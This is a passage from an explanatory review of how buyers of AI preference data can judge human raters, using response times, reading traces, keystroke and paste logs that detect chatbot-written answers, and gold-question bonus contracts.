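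A buyer can separate the two causes by comparing raters on the same pair, since its difficulty is roughly the same for all of them. On the hard pair, the somewhat hasty rater takes half as long as the careful rater on average. But the buyer would need averages over many pairs, because the times for single decisions vary too much. The careful rater's times on the hard pair have a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.80.

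Large preference datasets usually contain only one judgement per comparison, so a buyer would have to estimate how long each pair should take from its length and difficulty. Pei and colleagues similarly used the size and complexity of photos to predict the quality of the boxes.

*Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) shows that when the model's two bounds are equally far from the starting point, the average decision time is the same whichever option the person picks. So for one pair and one rater with a fixed level of caution, mistakes take as long on average as good choices. Response time is related to quality only because raters differ in caution and pairs differ in difficulty. More caution makes answers slower but better, while more difficulty makes them slower and worse.

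All of this concerns the time spent deciding, but a browser log also includes the time spent reading and clicking. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that researchers often treat this extra time as constant when people compare images, but that it may depend on the text when people read. When a comparison runs to several hundred words, reading probably takes up most of the recorded time.

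### Response time as a measure of preference strength

If people choose quickly when their preference is clear, a fast choice could be useful information rather than a warning sign. A click records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Several research teams have tried to infer the strength of the preference from response time, which takes no extra effort to collect.

Response times should help most when preferences are strong. Suppose the careful rater, with a = 1, compares two pairs of answers, one with v = 2 and the other with v = 3. The favoured answer wins 98% of the time on the first pair and 99.8% on the second, so a developer would need a great many choices to tell the pairs apart. The mean decision time, however, is almost a third shorter on the second pair, at 0.33 compared with 0.48.

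A simple calculation recovers v. If each choice of the favoured answer counts as 1 and each choice of the other as −1, the careful rater's average choice on the easy pair is 0.96. Dividing this by the average time of 0.48 gives 2, the correct value of v.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* used this ratio in a program that tries to find a person's favourite option within a limited time. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated the program's questions and the participant's answers. In all three datasets, the program chose the wrong option less often when it used response times as well as choices. In a separate test on artificial data, response times helped mainly when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

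Sawarni and colleagues extended the idea to neural-network reward models. Their method needs an estimate of the average response time for each pair, and they designed the training objective so that small errors in this estimate have very little effect on the learned reward. For linear reward models, they proved that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences, and that their method avoids this. They tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of AI-generated images and preferences. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times. The method estimated the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone.

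*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that choices alone are not, in general, enough for a reward model to adapt to a new type of rater from a set of examples. Choices and response times together are enough, provided that people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

That condition seriously limits all three results. The simulated people followed the same model that the methods assumed, and none of them got distracted. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* itself warns that response times from crowdsourcing platforms may be unreliable because participants' attention varies.

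Haste also distorts the estimate, because dividing average choice by average time gives v/a, which equals v only when a = 1. For the very hasty rater on the easy pair, the result is about 6.7 instead of 2. Anyone who assumed that all raters were equally cautious would conclude that this rater's preference was more than three times as strong as the careful rater's, even though the two differ only in how much they hurried.

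### A test with recorded times

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing times only within the same rater's work. Their method assumes only that, among similar comparisons by one rater, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences, without assuming how strong a preference a given number of seconds indicates. It ranks those comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones.

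In simulations, the method matched ordinary training on choices with 61% to 83% as much data. The gain was smallest when the simulated times came from the drift-diffusion model, where accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7%. Ranking all the simulated raters together, despite their different speeds, reduced accuracy to 69.9%, which was worse than ignoring the times.

Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI answers and software recorded how long each comparison took. Four people judged each pair, but the researchers trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair to imitate normal practice. They ranked each rater's comparisons by time within groups of similar text length. They also tried other measures of preference strength, including whether raters called their preference slight or clear and how much the four raters agreed. As a control, they used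 random rankings.

The table shows average scores on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, over 30 training runs.

| Measure of preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Random rankings | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Rater's own statement | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6% |

Ranking by real response times worked no better than ranking at random, and both were clearly worse than using no ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were too contaminated, since they included the time raters spent stating how strong their preference was, judging the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and giving reasons. The time spent on the choice itself may still contain a useful signal, but the result shows that a buyer can't treat the total time from an ordinary rating task as preference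 strength.

Agreement worked best. With it, the reward model needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the score it reached with choices alone. But agreement needs four judgements for every comparison, so a buyer would still pay for about 2.8 times as many judgements.

### Where raters look

A rater who reads both answers closely can take as long as one who reads the first line and then takes a break. De Langis and colleagues therefore recorded what raters were reading. They blurred all the text on the page, so raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Earlier psychological research had found that this method gives results comparable to eye tracking without special equipment.

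The researchers sampled 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific. Each rater completed a tutorial, judged ten pairs and received $3, so every pair had three raters. The software added up the time the cursor spent on each word, ignoring stops shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than four seconds. The researchers counted the prompt or an answer as read if the rater spent at least one second on it.

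The analysis excluded the 1.9% of judgements in which the rater had uncovered less than a tenth of the words. Some of these may have been accidental clicks, but the exclusion also removed the clearest cases of carelessness. The results therefore describe differences among raters who did at least some of the reading.

In 54% of judgements, the rater went back to a section after leaving it. Raters returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. When raters re-read anything, they read the answer they chose last 74% of the time, which the researchers interpret as a final check before submitting. Re-reading was no more common when the two answers were similar in meaning. Most raters re-read on some of their ten pairs and not on others.

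Raters often stopped before the end of an answer. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected answer and 15.6 in the chosen one, mostly near the end. This fits the idea that people often recognise a bad answer early. Stopping early can also cause mistakes, for example if a friendly answer puts a dangerous instruction in its last paragraph. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of answers to encourage raters to finish reading.

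Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. If the two answers in a pair are about equally popular overall, an alpha of 0.25 means two raters make the same choice roughly five times in eight. The researchers then compared the reading patterns of raters who agreed with those of raters who disagreed.

- Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed.
- Going back and forth between the two answers, which nearly 18% did, was more common among raters who disagreed.
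- Raters who disagreed moved between sections slightly more often, 2.56 times on average compared with 2.42.
- They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.
- The share of words uncovered was almost the same, 57% for those who disagreed and 58% for those who agreed.

The first two results seem to conflict, since going back and forth is a kind of re-reading. De Langis and colleagues see re-reading as deliberate review and repeated switching as indecision. This distinction is plausible, but it makes a simple rule hard to write. They suggest flagging raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure of their answers, yet in their data re-reading itself was associated with more agreement.

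All these differences are small. If the test for re-reading used about 3,000 judgements, the result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, or a gap of roughly six percentage points in how often the two groups re-read. The difference in the number of moves is about a seventh of a standard deviation. If a pair of raters who disagreed were compared with a pair who agreed, the pair who disagreed would have made more moves only about 54% of the time. The statistical tests also seem to treat the judgements as independent, although each rater made ten of them, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

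The blurring may have changed the behaviour it was meant to record. In a pilot study with 68 participants, 20 commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, and some of them felt it helped them concentrate, but seven disliked it, mainly because it slowed them down. Rereading a blurred paragraph takes more effort than glancing back at a visible one, so people may reread more often in ordinary tasks.

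### Slow raters and careful raters

The reading study doesn't support the idea that slower reading is more careful. Raters who disagreed took about 7% longer per word. Difficult pairs alone could explain this result, so it doesn't show that slow readers are worse raters. In the drift-diffusion example, two equally careful raters would agree 96% of the time on the easy pair but only 52% of the time on the hard pair, which would take them twice as long.

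A rater who disagrees with the others may be right. For example, a rater who reads to the end and finds a serious error will disagree with two who chose the longer answer without much thought, and the careful rater's logged reading time will be long.

Shi and colleagues found some contrary evidence. Their interface used a language model to break each answer into short claims, then highlighted the relevant ones and linked similar claims across the two answers. In an experiment, 160 people on Prolific judged five pairs with this interface and five with an ordinary one. With the new interface, they took 18 seconds longer on average, and their accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%. When the researchers excluded participants who were fully certain of their answers, the gain was 6.4 points.

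The extra time may have helped, but people spent some of it learning the tool, and the tool also changed what they saw, so the experiment doesn't show that the same people would have done better with 18 more seconds on the ordinary page. Accuracy meant matching the HH-RLHF labels, many of which are questionable.

People can also be slow because they are tired, interrupted or unfamiliar with the subject, rather than careful. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot users were, if anything, slower than everyone else. A minimum time based on the length of the text can still identify raters who could not have read enough to judge. Above that minimum, rewarding slowness would penalise people who spot a bad answer quickly and encourage others to leave the page open.

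A better test would give many raters the same pairs, with the better answer in each already known, and check whether those who took longer on a pair were more often right. De Langis and colleagues' data come close, because three people read each pair and the log shows what they read. But the better answers aren't known, so the data can show only whether the slower reader sided with the majority.

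## Keystroke and paste logs used to find chatbot-written answers

Raters who write something leave a much more detailed log than raters who only read and click. Since 2023, researchers have used such logs to look for chatbot-written answers.

### Summaries on Mechanical Turk in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early attempt in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), about half a year after ChatGPT's release. They reran a task from a 2019 study in which people on Mechanical Turk condensed the abstract of a medical paper into a short summary. The 2019 researchers wanted to see how information gets lost as people pass it on, so even a good chatbot summary would have been useless to them. The rerun asked for about 100 words, paid $1 per summary, and collected 46 different summaries from 44 people.

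To estimate how many summaries came from a chatbot, the researchers trained a text classifier, which is an output check because it looks only at the finished summary. They trained it on 128 human summaries from the 2019 study, the 16 original abstracts, and 320 summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time on new summaries, and 97% of the time when the abstracts were new as well. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, had recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The researchers attributed their classifier's success to a lack of variety in ChatGPT's summaries.

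The classifier gives each summary a probability of being synthetic, so the estimated share of synthetic summaries depends on the cut-off chosen. With a cut-off of 50%, it flagged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46%. With a cut-off of 98%, it flagged 15, or 33%. These two results give the paper's main estimate of 33–46%. The uncertainty from having only 46 summaries is larger, ranging from 20% to 61%.

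Veselovsky and colleagues credit this estimate to a combination of keystroke detection and text classification, but both ends of the range come from the classifier alone. They used the keystroke logs afterwards to check the classifier. Raters had typed only five of the summaries entirely in the text box, and the classifier judged all five to be human, which Veselovsky and colleagues took as a sign of a low false positive rate. Five cases are weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a fifth of all human-written summaries would still pass five in a row about a third of the time.

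Paste logs alone would have led to a very different answer, because 41 of the 46 summaries (89%) involved pasting. Many raters had copied phrases or the whole abstract and then reworked them. The researchers therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each summary shared with its abstract. The classifier had flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries in which that stretch made up less than a tenth of the abstract. So the useful signal was pasted text that did not come from the task itself. Xu and Malkin later used the same idea in their rule about text pasted from elsewhere.

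### Requests and barriers

A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, moved the task to Prolific. In the first round, they told participants nothing about chatbots. In the journal version, which reports results for 161 people, they estimated chatbot use at 33% to 35%, depending on how they counted it.

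Only 53% of these people had pasted anything. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries that involved pasting (about 47 of 85) and 9% of the others (about 7 of 76). Flagging everyone who pasted would have caught most of the summaries that the classifier flagged, but nearly half of the people caught this way would have written summaries that the classifier labeled human-written.

In the second round, the researchers randomly assigned 720 people to nine groups, combining three request conditions with three barrier conditions. Some participants read a direct request not to use chatbots, some a vaguer appeal to use their own words, and some no request. For some, the page showed the abstract as an image, and for others it disabled copying and pasting. The researchers measured chatbot use with the classifier, by asking participants afterwards, and with a strict test for impossibly fast work and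 for bits of ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text. The table shows six of the nine groups.

| Group | Classifier's estimate | Admitted it | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no barrier | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Direct request only | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Abstract as image only | 21.5% | 10.4% | 2.6% |
| Pasting disabled only | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Direct request and image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
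| Direct request and no pasting | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

By the classifier's estimate, a direct request combined with either barrier cut chatbot use by a little over 40%. The vaguer appeal had no significant effect.

The direct request on its own lowered the classifier's estimate by less than four points, while the share of people who admitted using a chatbot fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. Each group had only about 80 people, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the request reduced admissions more than it reduced chatbot use. Only 11 of the 31 people whom the strict test caught admitted using a chatbot, so admissions were a poor guide to actual use anyway.

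The 0.0% in the last row doesn't show that nobody used ChatGPT, because nobody can paste in bits of its web page when pasting is off. The researchers note more generally that barriers to using chatbots can also remove the evidence that someone used one.

Prolific cites this research in its advice to customers, saying that clear instructions reduced AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Those figures come from the strict test, and with about 80 people in each group, the difference is about three people. The classifier's estimates for the same groups are 27.6% and 24.0%, so a researcher who relied on the strict test's figures would probably underestimate how much chatbot use remains after a polite request.

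The suspected chatbot summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, the study's measure of quality, compared with 31% for the others. They also resembled each other more. Asking people not to use chatbots slightly lowered keyword retention, even among summaries classified as human-written. The researchers think the request may have made people wary of reusing the abstract's wording.

### High scores from people who did not type their answers

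*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than the length of their answer required. Typing a 300-character answer normally takes at least 300 key presses, and more if the writer deletes anything. If the log contains only 40, the participant did not type most of the text.

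The researchers then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the final answer by hand, to see whether the person could have typed it. The method is unusually easy to verify because anyone with the log can repeat the comparison. But a mismatch proves only that the text was entered some other way. A chatbot is the most likely source, but dictation software could produce the same mismatch, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have outsourced their answers in other ways.

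About 9% of participants, some 80 people, submitted chatbot-written answers, even though the studies included measures to deter this. They outperformed the other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. At that upper limit, the average member of this group would have scored higher than about 93% of honest participants.

Most quality checks are designed to catch bad work, so they would have passed the people who used chatbots. A buyer who rewarded good work would even have favoured them. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 raters use a chatbot and score, on average, 1.5 standard deviations above the honest raters' average. About 45 of them will score above that level, as will about 61 of the 910 honest raters. If the buyer then hires only these top scorers for the next project, the share of chatbot users will rise from 9% to about 42%.

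The same people did worse on questions that needed only clicks. Their answers to questionnaires were less consistent, which suggests they paid little attention when they had no text to paste. They were also more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant, possibly because some were standing in for someone else. This combination could be a problem in AI training projects that ask raters to choose between two answers and then explain the choice, because a polished explanation from a chatbot could make a careless choice look considered.

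Answers that score high can still weaken an experiment. The researchers simulated how undetected cheating at this level affects statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. They found that it can shrink the measured effect by 10% and raise the number of participants needed by up to 30%.

If 9% of participants paste in chatbot answers, an experiment can need about 21% more people to detect the same effect. Suppose the true difference between two groups is half a standard deviation, so 128 participants give the usual 80% chance of detecting it. If the treatment doesn't influence the chatbot answers, they shrink the measured difference by 9%. The necessary sample grows with the inverse square of that difference, so the researchers need 128 / 0.91² ≈ 155 people.

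If the chatbot answers also score one standard deviation higher than the rest, they do more damage, because they widen the overall spread of scores by about 4%. Measured against that wider spread, the difference is 12.5% smaller than the true effect, and the study needs about 167 people, or 31% more.

### One survey on two platforms

The 2025 figure comes from Prolific, and the platform matters a great deal. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, admitting only people with an approval rate above 98% on both. They used their two paste rules and also asked participants at the end whether they had used AI. Together, these flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). With only four cases, the Prolific estimate is rough, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but that uncertainty is too small to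 explain the gap between the platforms.

About 41% of participants on Mechanical Turk also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Related addresses may mean that the participants were working together. The approval rates had evidently not screened out either problem.

The question about AI use flagged few people the paste rules had missed. Nobody on Prolific said yes. On Mechanical Turk, 19 people did, and the paste rules had already flagged 17 of them. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of those who said yes were clicking at random, which would make their answers a sign of carelessness rather than an admission of AI use.

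One participant pasted text that included the words "Ask ChatGPT" and deleted them before submitting, so they appeared only in the log. The words are the label of a button that appears when someone selects part of a ChatGPT reply.

Xu and Malkin also compared the flagged participants with everyone else, but these comparisons need care. In the four versions of the survey that allowed pasting, the rules flagged 46 people, 41 of whom came from Mechanical Turk. Of the 153 people the rules did not flag, only 8 came from Mechanical Turk. Any difference between the two groups is therefore almost entirely a difference between Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

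This affects the surprising result that the suspected chatbot users were, if anything, slower than the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that people overestimate how much time a chatbot saves. People on Mechanical Turk may also be slower whatever tools they use, for example because they are working on several tasks at once.

The same doubt applies to the comprehension question, a multiple-choice item that current chatbots answer easily. Only 67% of the suspected chatbot users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin attribute this to some people using a chatbot for the written answers and clicking through the rest without reading. That would also explain the inconsistent questionnaires in the 2025 keystroke study, but so would having many careless people on the platform.

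The two groups also differed in whom they said they would like to have dinner with, and this difference is harder to attribute to the platform. Of the 46 suspects, 16 named a scientist or technologist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 people did, and that group most often chose relatives and friends.

### Fast or slow

Many researchers still treat speed as evidence. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those, 44 had noticed chatbot use in their data, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. This tied with an AI-like writing style as the most common answer. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey too.)

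The summarisation experiment on Prolific gives some support for using these logs. In the journal version, people who admitted using a chatbot took 21.9% less time than the rest. When the page showed the abstract as an image or disabled pasting, the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

The tasks may explain why the two studies disagree. Condensing a long medical abstract by hand takes several minutes, so using a chatbot saves effort. Xu and Malkin's survey asked for a few short opinions, and copying each question into a chatbot and pasting the reply back may save no effort. Finishing quickly is therefore probably better evidence of chatbot use on long writing tasks than on short ones, and finishing slowly doesn't rule out chatbot use on either.

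### No known truth to compare with

Nobody knows which of Xu and Malkin's 250 participants used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin developed their rules by reading all the answers and logs, then found that the paste rules and the admissions together covered every case they had suspected from that reading. This suggests that the rules summarise their judgement well, but it is not an independent test because the rules came from the same data.

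The two readers who judged the written answers couldn't establish who had used a chatbot either. They passed 11 people whom the logs flagged, mostly on Mechanical Turk, and suspected 6 whom the logs didn't flag, mostly on Prolific. Xu and Malkin call these misclassifications by the readers, which assumes that the logs were right. But the readers would have been right about any of the 11 who had pasted in their own notes, and about any of the 6 who had read a chatbot's answer on their phone and typed it in. The logs and the readers could easily each have been wrong about some of these 17 people, and without knowing which ones, nobody can calculate a false positive rate for either method.

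Xu and Malkin had tried to collect data in which they knew who had used a chatbot. In a pilot study, they randomly assigned 88 student volunteers either to use one or not to. The students behaved differently from paid online participants. For instance, they didn't browse other websites during the survey, and some submitted a chatbot's multi-paragraph reply without shortening it. A detector trained on their data would have learned to catch unusually obvious cases. So researchers have to choose between observing natural behaviour without knowing who used a chatbot and telling participants whether to use one.

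### What happened when the page blocked pasting

If people mostly enter chatbot text by pasting it, blocking paste is an obvious remedy. Xu and Malkin tried this with 51 people on Mechanical Turk.

- At least 14 of them (27.5%) may still have used AI.
- Another measure, their own admissions, gave 16 (31.4%).
- The answers of 15 (29.4%) were of low quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question, or "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.
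- For 7 (13.7%), the log contained no keystrokes at all.

The people with missing keystrokes may have switched off the script, which would have let them paste freely. Xu and Malkin tested separately for software agents and found no sign of them. Some answers still looked chatbot-written. For example, one person used 72 words to explain why they wanted to have dinner with the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace.

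The rates of AI use before and after pasting was blocked, 83.7% and 27.5%, can't be compared directly because they were measured differently. The first comes mainly from paste rules, which can't work on a page without pasting, and the second from the researchers' reading of the remaining evidence. Participants' own admissions, the only measure common to both versions, fell much less, from 38.8% to 31.4%. The block may have stopped many people from using chatbots, or many may have kept using them undetected.

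Xu and Malkin consider the poor answers a drawback, and advise researchers to keep allowing pasting and to log it. Prolific instead recommends disabling pasting, based on the summarisation experiment. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 10 of the 31 researchers who had noticed chatbot use and taken precautions against it had blocked pasting.

The two recommendations are based on evidence from different platforms. The summarisation experiment took place on Prolific, where most people seem willing to do the work themselves if using a chatbot becomes inconvenient. Xu and Malkin tested the block only on Mechanical Turk, and they expect it to work better elsewhere.

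The low-quality answers on Mechanical Turk may not be a loss, since many of these workers would probably have pasted in something fluent if pasting hadn't been blocked. A buyer who wants human opinions can easily spot and discard an answer like "traffic jam", but a plausible chatbot answer to the same question would have stayed in the data. A script can also still log attempts to paste when pasting is blocked.

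### Text that someone retyped

People can get around a block on pasting by retyping the chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that many survey participants bother. Students writing graded essays have more reason to, and most of the research on retyping comes from education. Researchers in those studies have the advantage of knowing how each text was produced.

In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024), Crossley, Holmes and colleagues compared 500 essays that people had composed with 500 that other people had copied. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the composed essays before ChatGPT's release. The researchers chose these essays from a collection of 4,992 because experienced raters had given them good marks, which made them more like a chatbot's work. They then hired other people to retype one essay each, word for word. The text was nearly identical in both sets, so only the typing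 could distinguish copying from composing.

A random forest trained on 70% of the essays misclassified three of the remaining 300, an accuracy of 99%.

| Measure | Composed | Retyped |
|---|---|---|
| Average pause (counting pauses over 0.2 seconds) | 1.6 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Revisions | 126 | 52 |
| Pauses in the middle of a word | 409 | 765 |

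People who compose their own text pause before sentences to think and go back to revise, while people who copy text move steadily forward and pause in the middle of words, probably to look at the original again.

The 99% applies to rather extreme cases. Crossley and colleagues told the copyists to reproduce the essay exactly, and discarded copies that strayed too far from the original. Someone trying to pass off a chatbot's essay as their own could change words while typing or go back and edit. The two sets also came from different people at different times, so the model may have picked up differences unrelated to copying.

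The paper's table and text differ on whether one or two of the model's three errors were composed essays that it classified as copied. The text describes two, both well written and free of spelling mistakes, and says one of the writers deleted nothing. Crossley and colleagues offer two explanations, which fit the log equally well: the writers may have used an early AI model, or they may have planned their sentences carefully and typed them with few changes.

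### Text that someone paraphrased

*LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025) added the more realistic case of paraphrase. In a supervised room, 69 Korean university students each wrote short answers in three ways: unaided, by rewording a ChatGPT answer, and by retyping a ChatGPT answer exactly. A researcher checked that they followed the instructions. The models then classified work by students who were not in the training data.

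The researchers tried three kinds of model with two sets of measurements. One set covered how long a person holds each key down and how long they take to reach the next. The other covered the rhythm of writing, such as pauses, bursts and deletions. For comparison, 18 Korean speakers sorted a sample of the finished texts without seeing any logs.

| How the student produced the text | Keystroke models correct | Human readers correct |
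|---|---|---|
| Wrote it unaided | 83–95% | 69% |
| Paraphrased ChatGPT | 71–87% | 42% |
| Retyped ChatGPT | 94–100% | 49% |

The models classified retyped text correctly almost every time. When they misclassified a paraphrase, they usually labelled it as original writing, probably because a person who rewords a text has to stop and think about sentences much as an author does.

The readers scored very poorly in this table, but a buyer cares more about whether someone used a chatbot than about how they copied from it. The readers often labelled paraphrased text as retyped, and if those answers count as successes, they caught about 80% of the paraphrases. The models caught between 71% and 90% by the same standard. The clear advantage of the logs was that they led to fewer false accusations. The readers wrongly flagged 31% of honest writers, while the models wrongly flagged between 5% and 17%.

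The models' accuracy also depended on the kind of question. Roh and colleagues trained some of the models on easier questions, such as naming two historical figures, and tested them on harder ones, such as how to make public spaces more accessible, and vice versa. Models that used key timing fell below 72% accuracy, while those that used writing rhythm, such as pauses and revisions, stayed between 81% and 87%. A buyer who trains a detector on one task and uses it on another should therefore prefer writing rhythm to key timing.

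*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports more errors in similar experiments in English with students in India. Models built from decision trees missed about 4% of retyped ChatGPT answers and 16% of paraphrased ones. A neural network did better on the paraphrased answers overall but worse on the retyped ones. Across both datasets, the models each wrongly flagged between 12% and 28% of honest texts. The AI-assisted session always came after the honest one, so the models may partly have learned how people type when they are more practised or tired.

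Error rates this high would make the models useless for screening a platform like Prolific. If 9% of 1,000 raters used AI, even at the lowest of these false positive rates, a model would flag about 110 honest people, more than the 90 who used AI.

The detectors also performed badly on data unlike their training data. Mehta and colleagues trained one of the tree models on two older collections of typing, which contained composed and copied text but no chatbot answers, and tested it on the ChatGPT data. It put almost everything in one class and missed 95% of the AI-assisted answers. Its F1 score, the paper's main measure, was still 72%, but a program that always gave the same answer could score 67% on a test with equal numbers of honest and assisted texts.

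In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed chatbot use. Of these, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers, 7 had withheld payment and 13 had taken no action. Most of the evidence for their suspicions was less systematic than a keystroke model, since the most common signs were writing style and speed.

### Where the idea came from

In one of the older collections that Mehta and colleagues used, participants first wrote short essays, for example on gun control, and then retyped essays of their own. The models told the composed texts from the retyped ones fairly well, getting between 10% and 14% of each kind wrong. Both kinds were in the participants' own words, so the models detect copying even when people copy from themselves.

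A log can give good evidence of how a rater entered a text, such as by pasting 80 words at once or typing 300 words in order with hardly any changes, but it can't show where the words came from. A rater who drafts an answer on paper and then types it up will look in the log like someone copying from a chatbot.

The reverse case is harder to deal with. Suppose a rater has to choose between the two answers to the question about bleach and vinegar and explain the choice. The rater asks a chatbot on a phone, reads that answer B describes a toxic mixture, and types a sentence about it, with pauses and corrections. The log accurately shows that the rater composed the sentence, but it doesn't show that the judgement came from the chatbot.

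Many cases fall between these two. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* describes participants who use a chatbot for only part of a task, such as translating or wording an answer. A rater with a firm opinion and poor English might write the opinion in another language, have a chatbot translate it and paste in the result. Xu and Malkin counted any help with writing as AI use, because a researcher can't tell an answer the chatbot corrected from one it invented. Both are unusable to a buyer who wants samples of human writing, but the translated opinion is still good data for a buyer who wants to know which answer the rater prefers. For the second buyer, a rule that rejects it would mostly penalise people working in a second language.

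All these studies concern written answers. A rater who only picks A or B types nothing, so there are no typing pauses or revisions to examine. If the rater photographs the screen and asks a chatbot on a phone, the log shows several seconds without activity and then a click, much as it would for someone who had stopped to read.

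## Checks that use only the answers: gold questions, repeated items and peer prediction

When the browser log shows nothing unusual, the buyer can still check the raters' answers. Raters can't switch off these checks, and recent versions are much more sophisticated than counting failed attention checks.

### A bonus for passing gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues treat gold questions as part of a contract. The company mixes n gold questions into the work and estimates the rater's effort from the answers to them. It pays a base amount, plus a bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark. The rater knows these terms and decides how hard to work by weighing the chance of the bonus against the effort of earning it.

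If a rater's effort stayed fixed, a diligent rater's chance of missing the bonus would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions, n, and luck would soon matter little. But once passing is almost certain, a rater can ease off a little and still almost certainly pass, so they keep easing off until their effort is only just above the pass mark, where luck matters again.

The main theorem measures what this costs the company. Let C be the company's best payoff if it could observe and dictate effort, and Cₙ its best payoff when it has only n gold answers and a bonus to offer. Under standard assumptions (for example, that raters dislike risk and find each extra bit of effort harder), the gap satisfies

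C − Cₙ = O(1/√(n log n)),

which means that it shrinks at least this fast, up to a constant factor. For contracts that get the rater to choose the ideal effort, no other pass mark or bonus gives a better rate in general. The gap exists because a hard-working rater can still miss the bonus through bad luck, and the company has to pay extra to make that risk acceptable.

In a simple case from the proof, each gold answer gets a score that varies around the rater's effort with a standard deviation of 1. If the size of the bonus makes the remaining constants cancel, the rater aims √(log n / n) above the pass mark.

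| Gold questions | Effort above the pass mark | Chance of missing the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.7% |

A rater who kept the margin of 0.21 with 400 questions would miss the bonus only about once in 110,000 times, so the company has to allow for raters easing off when it sets the pass mark.

The company could instead pay in proportion to the average score on the gold questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the gap then shrinks at the rate 1/n, and that no contract can make it shrink faster. Quadrupling the number of gold questions cuts the gap to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus. However, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues, proportional pay gives the company less control over which level of effort the rater chooses.

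### Which questions to use as gold

A gold question for preference work needs a nearly certain answer and the same format as the other items. Liu, Cai and colleagues use an existing reward model to find candidates. If the model gives a probability p that answer A is preferred, its certainty about the pair is 2|p − ½|, which is 0.96 for p = 0.98 and 0.10 for p = 0.55. The company takes the pairs with the highest certainty, and experts can then remove any that look doubtful. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs it was most certain about. They recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because raters can game a very small set.

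They tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were checks. For half the participants, these were gold questions that the reward model had selected. The other half got the same two pairs with an added instruction to pick a particular answer, as in an ordinary attention check. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on an attention question that looked like the others.

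| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other items, people who passed | Accuracy on other items, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real gold questions separated good raters from worse ones more clearly, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two gaps is about four points, and its standard error is about five points even if half of each group passed, because each person's accuracy was based on only seven items. The experiment also had no group without a bonus, so it can't show whether gold questions make people work harder.

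Another weakness of selecting test pairs with a reward model is that pairs that are easy for the model are probably easy for a chatbot too, so an AI-assisted rater should pass. Passing is also weak evidence of how someone handles close calls.

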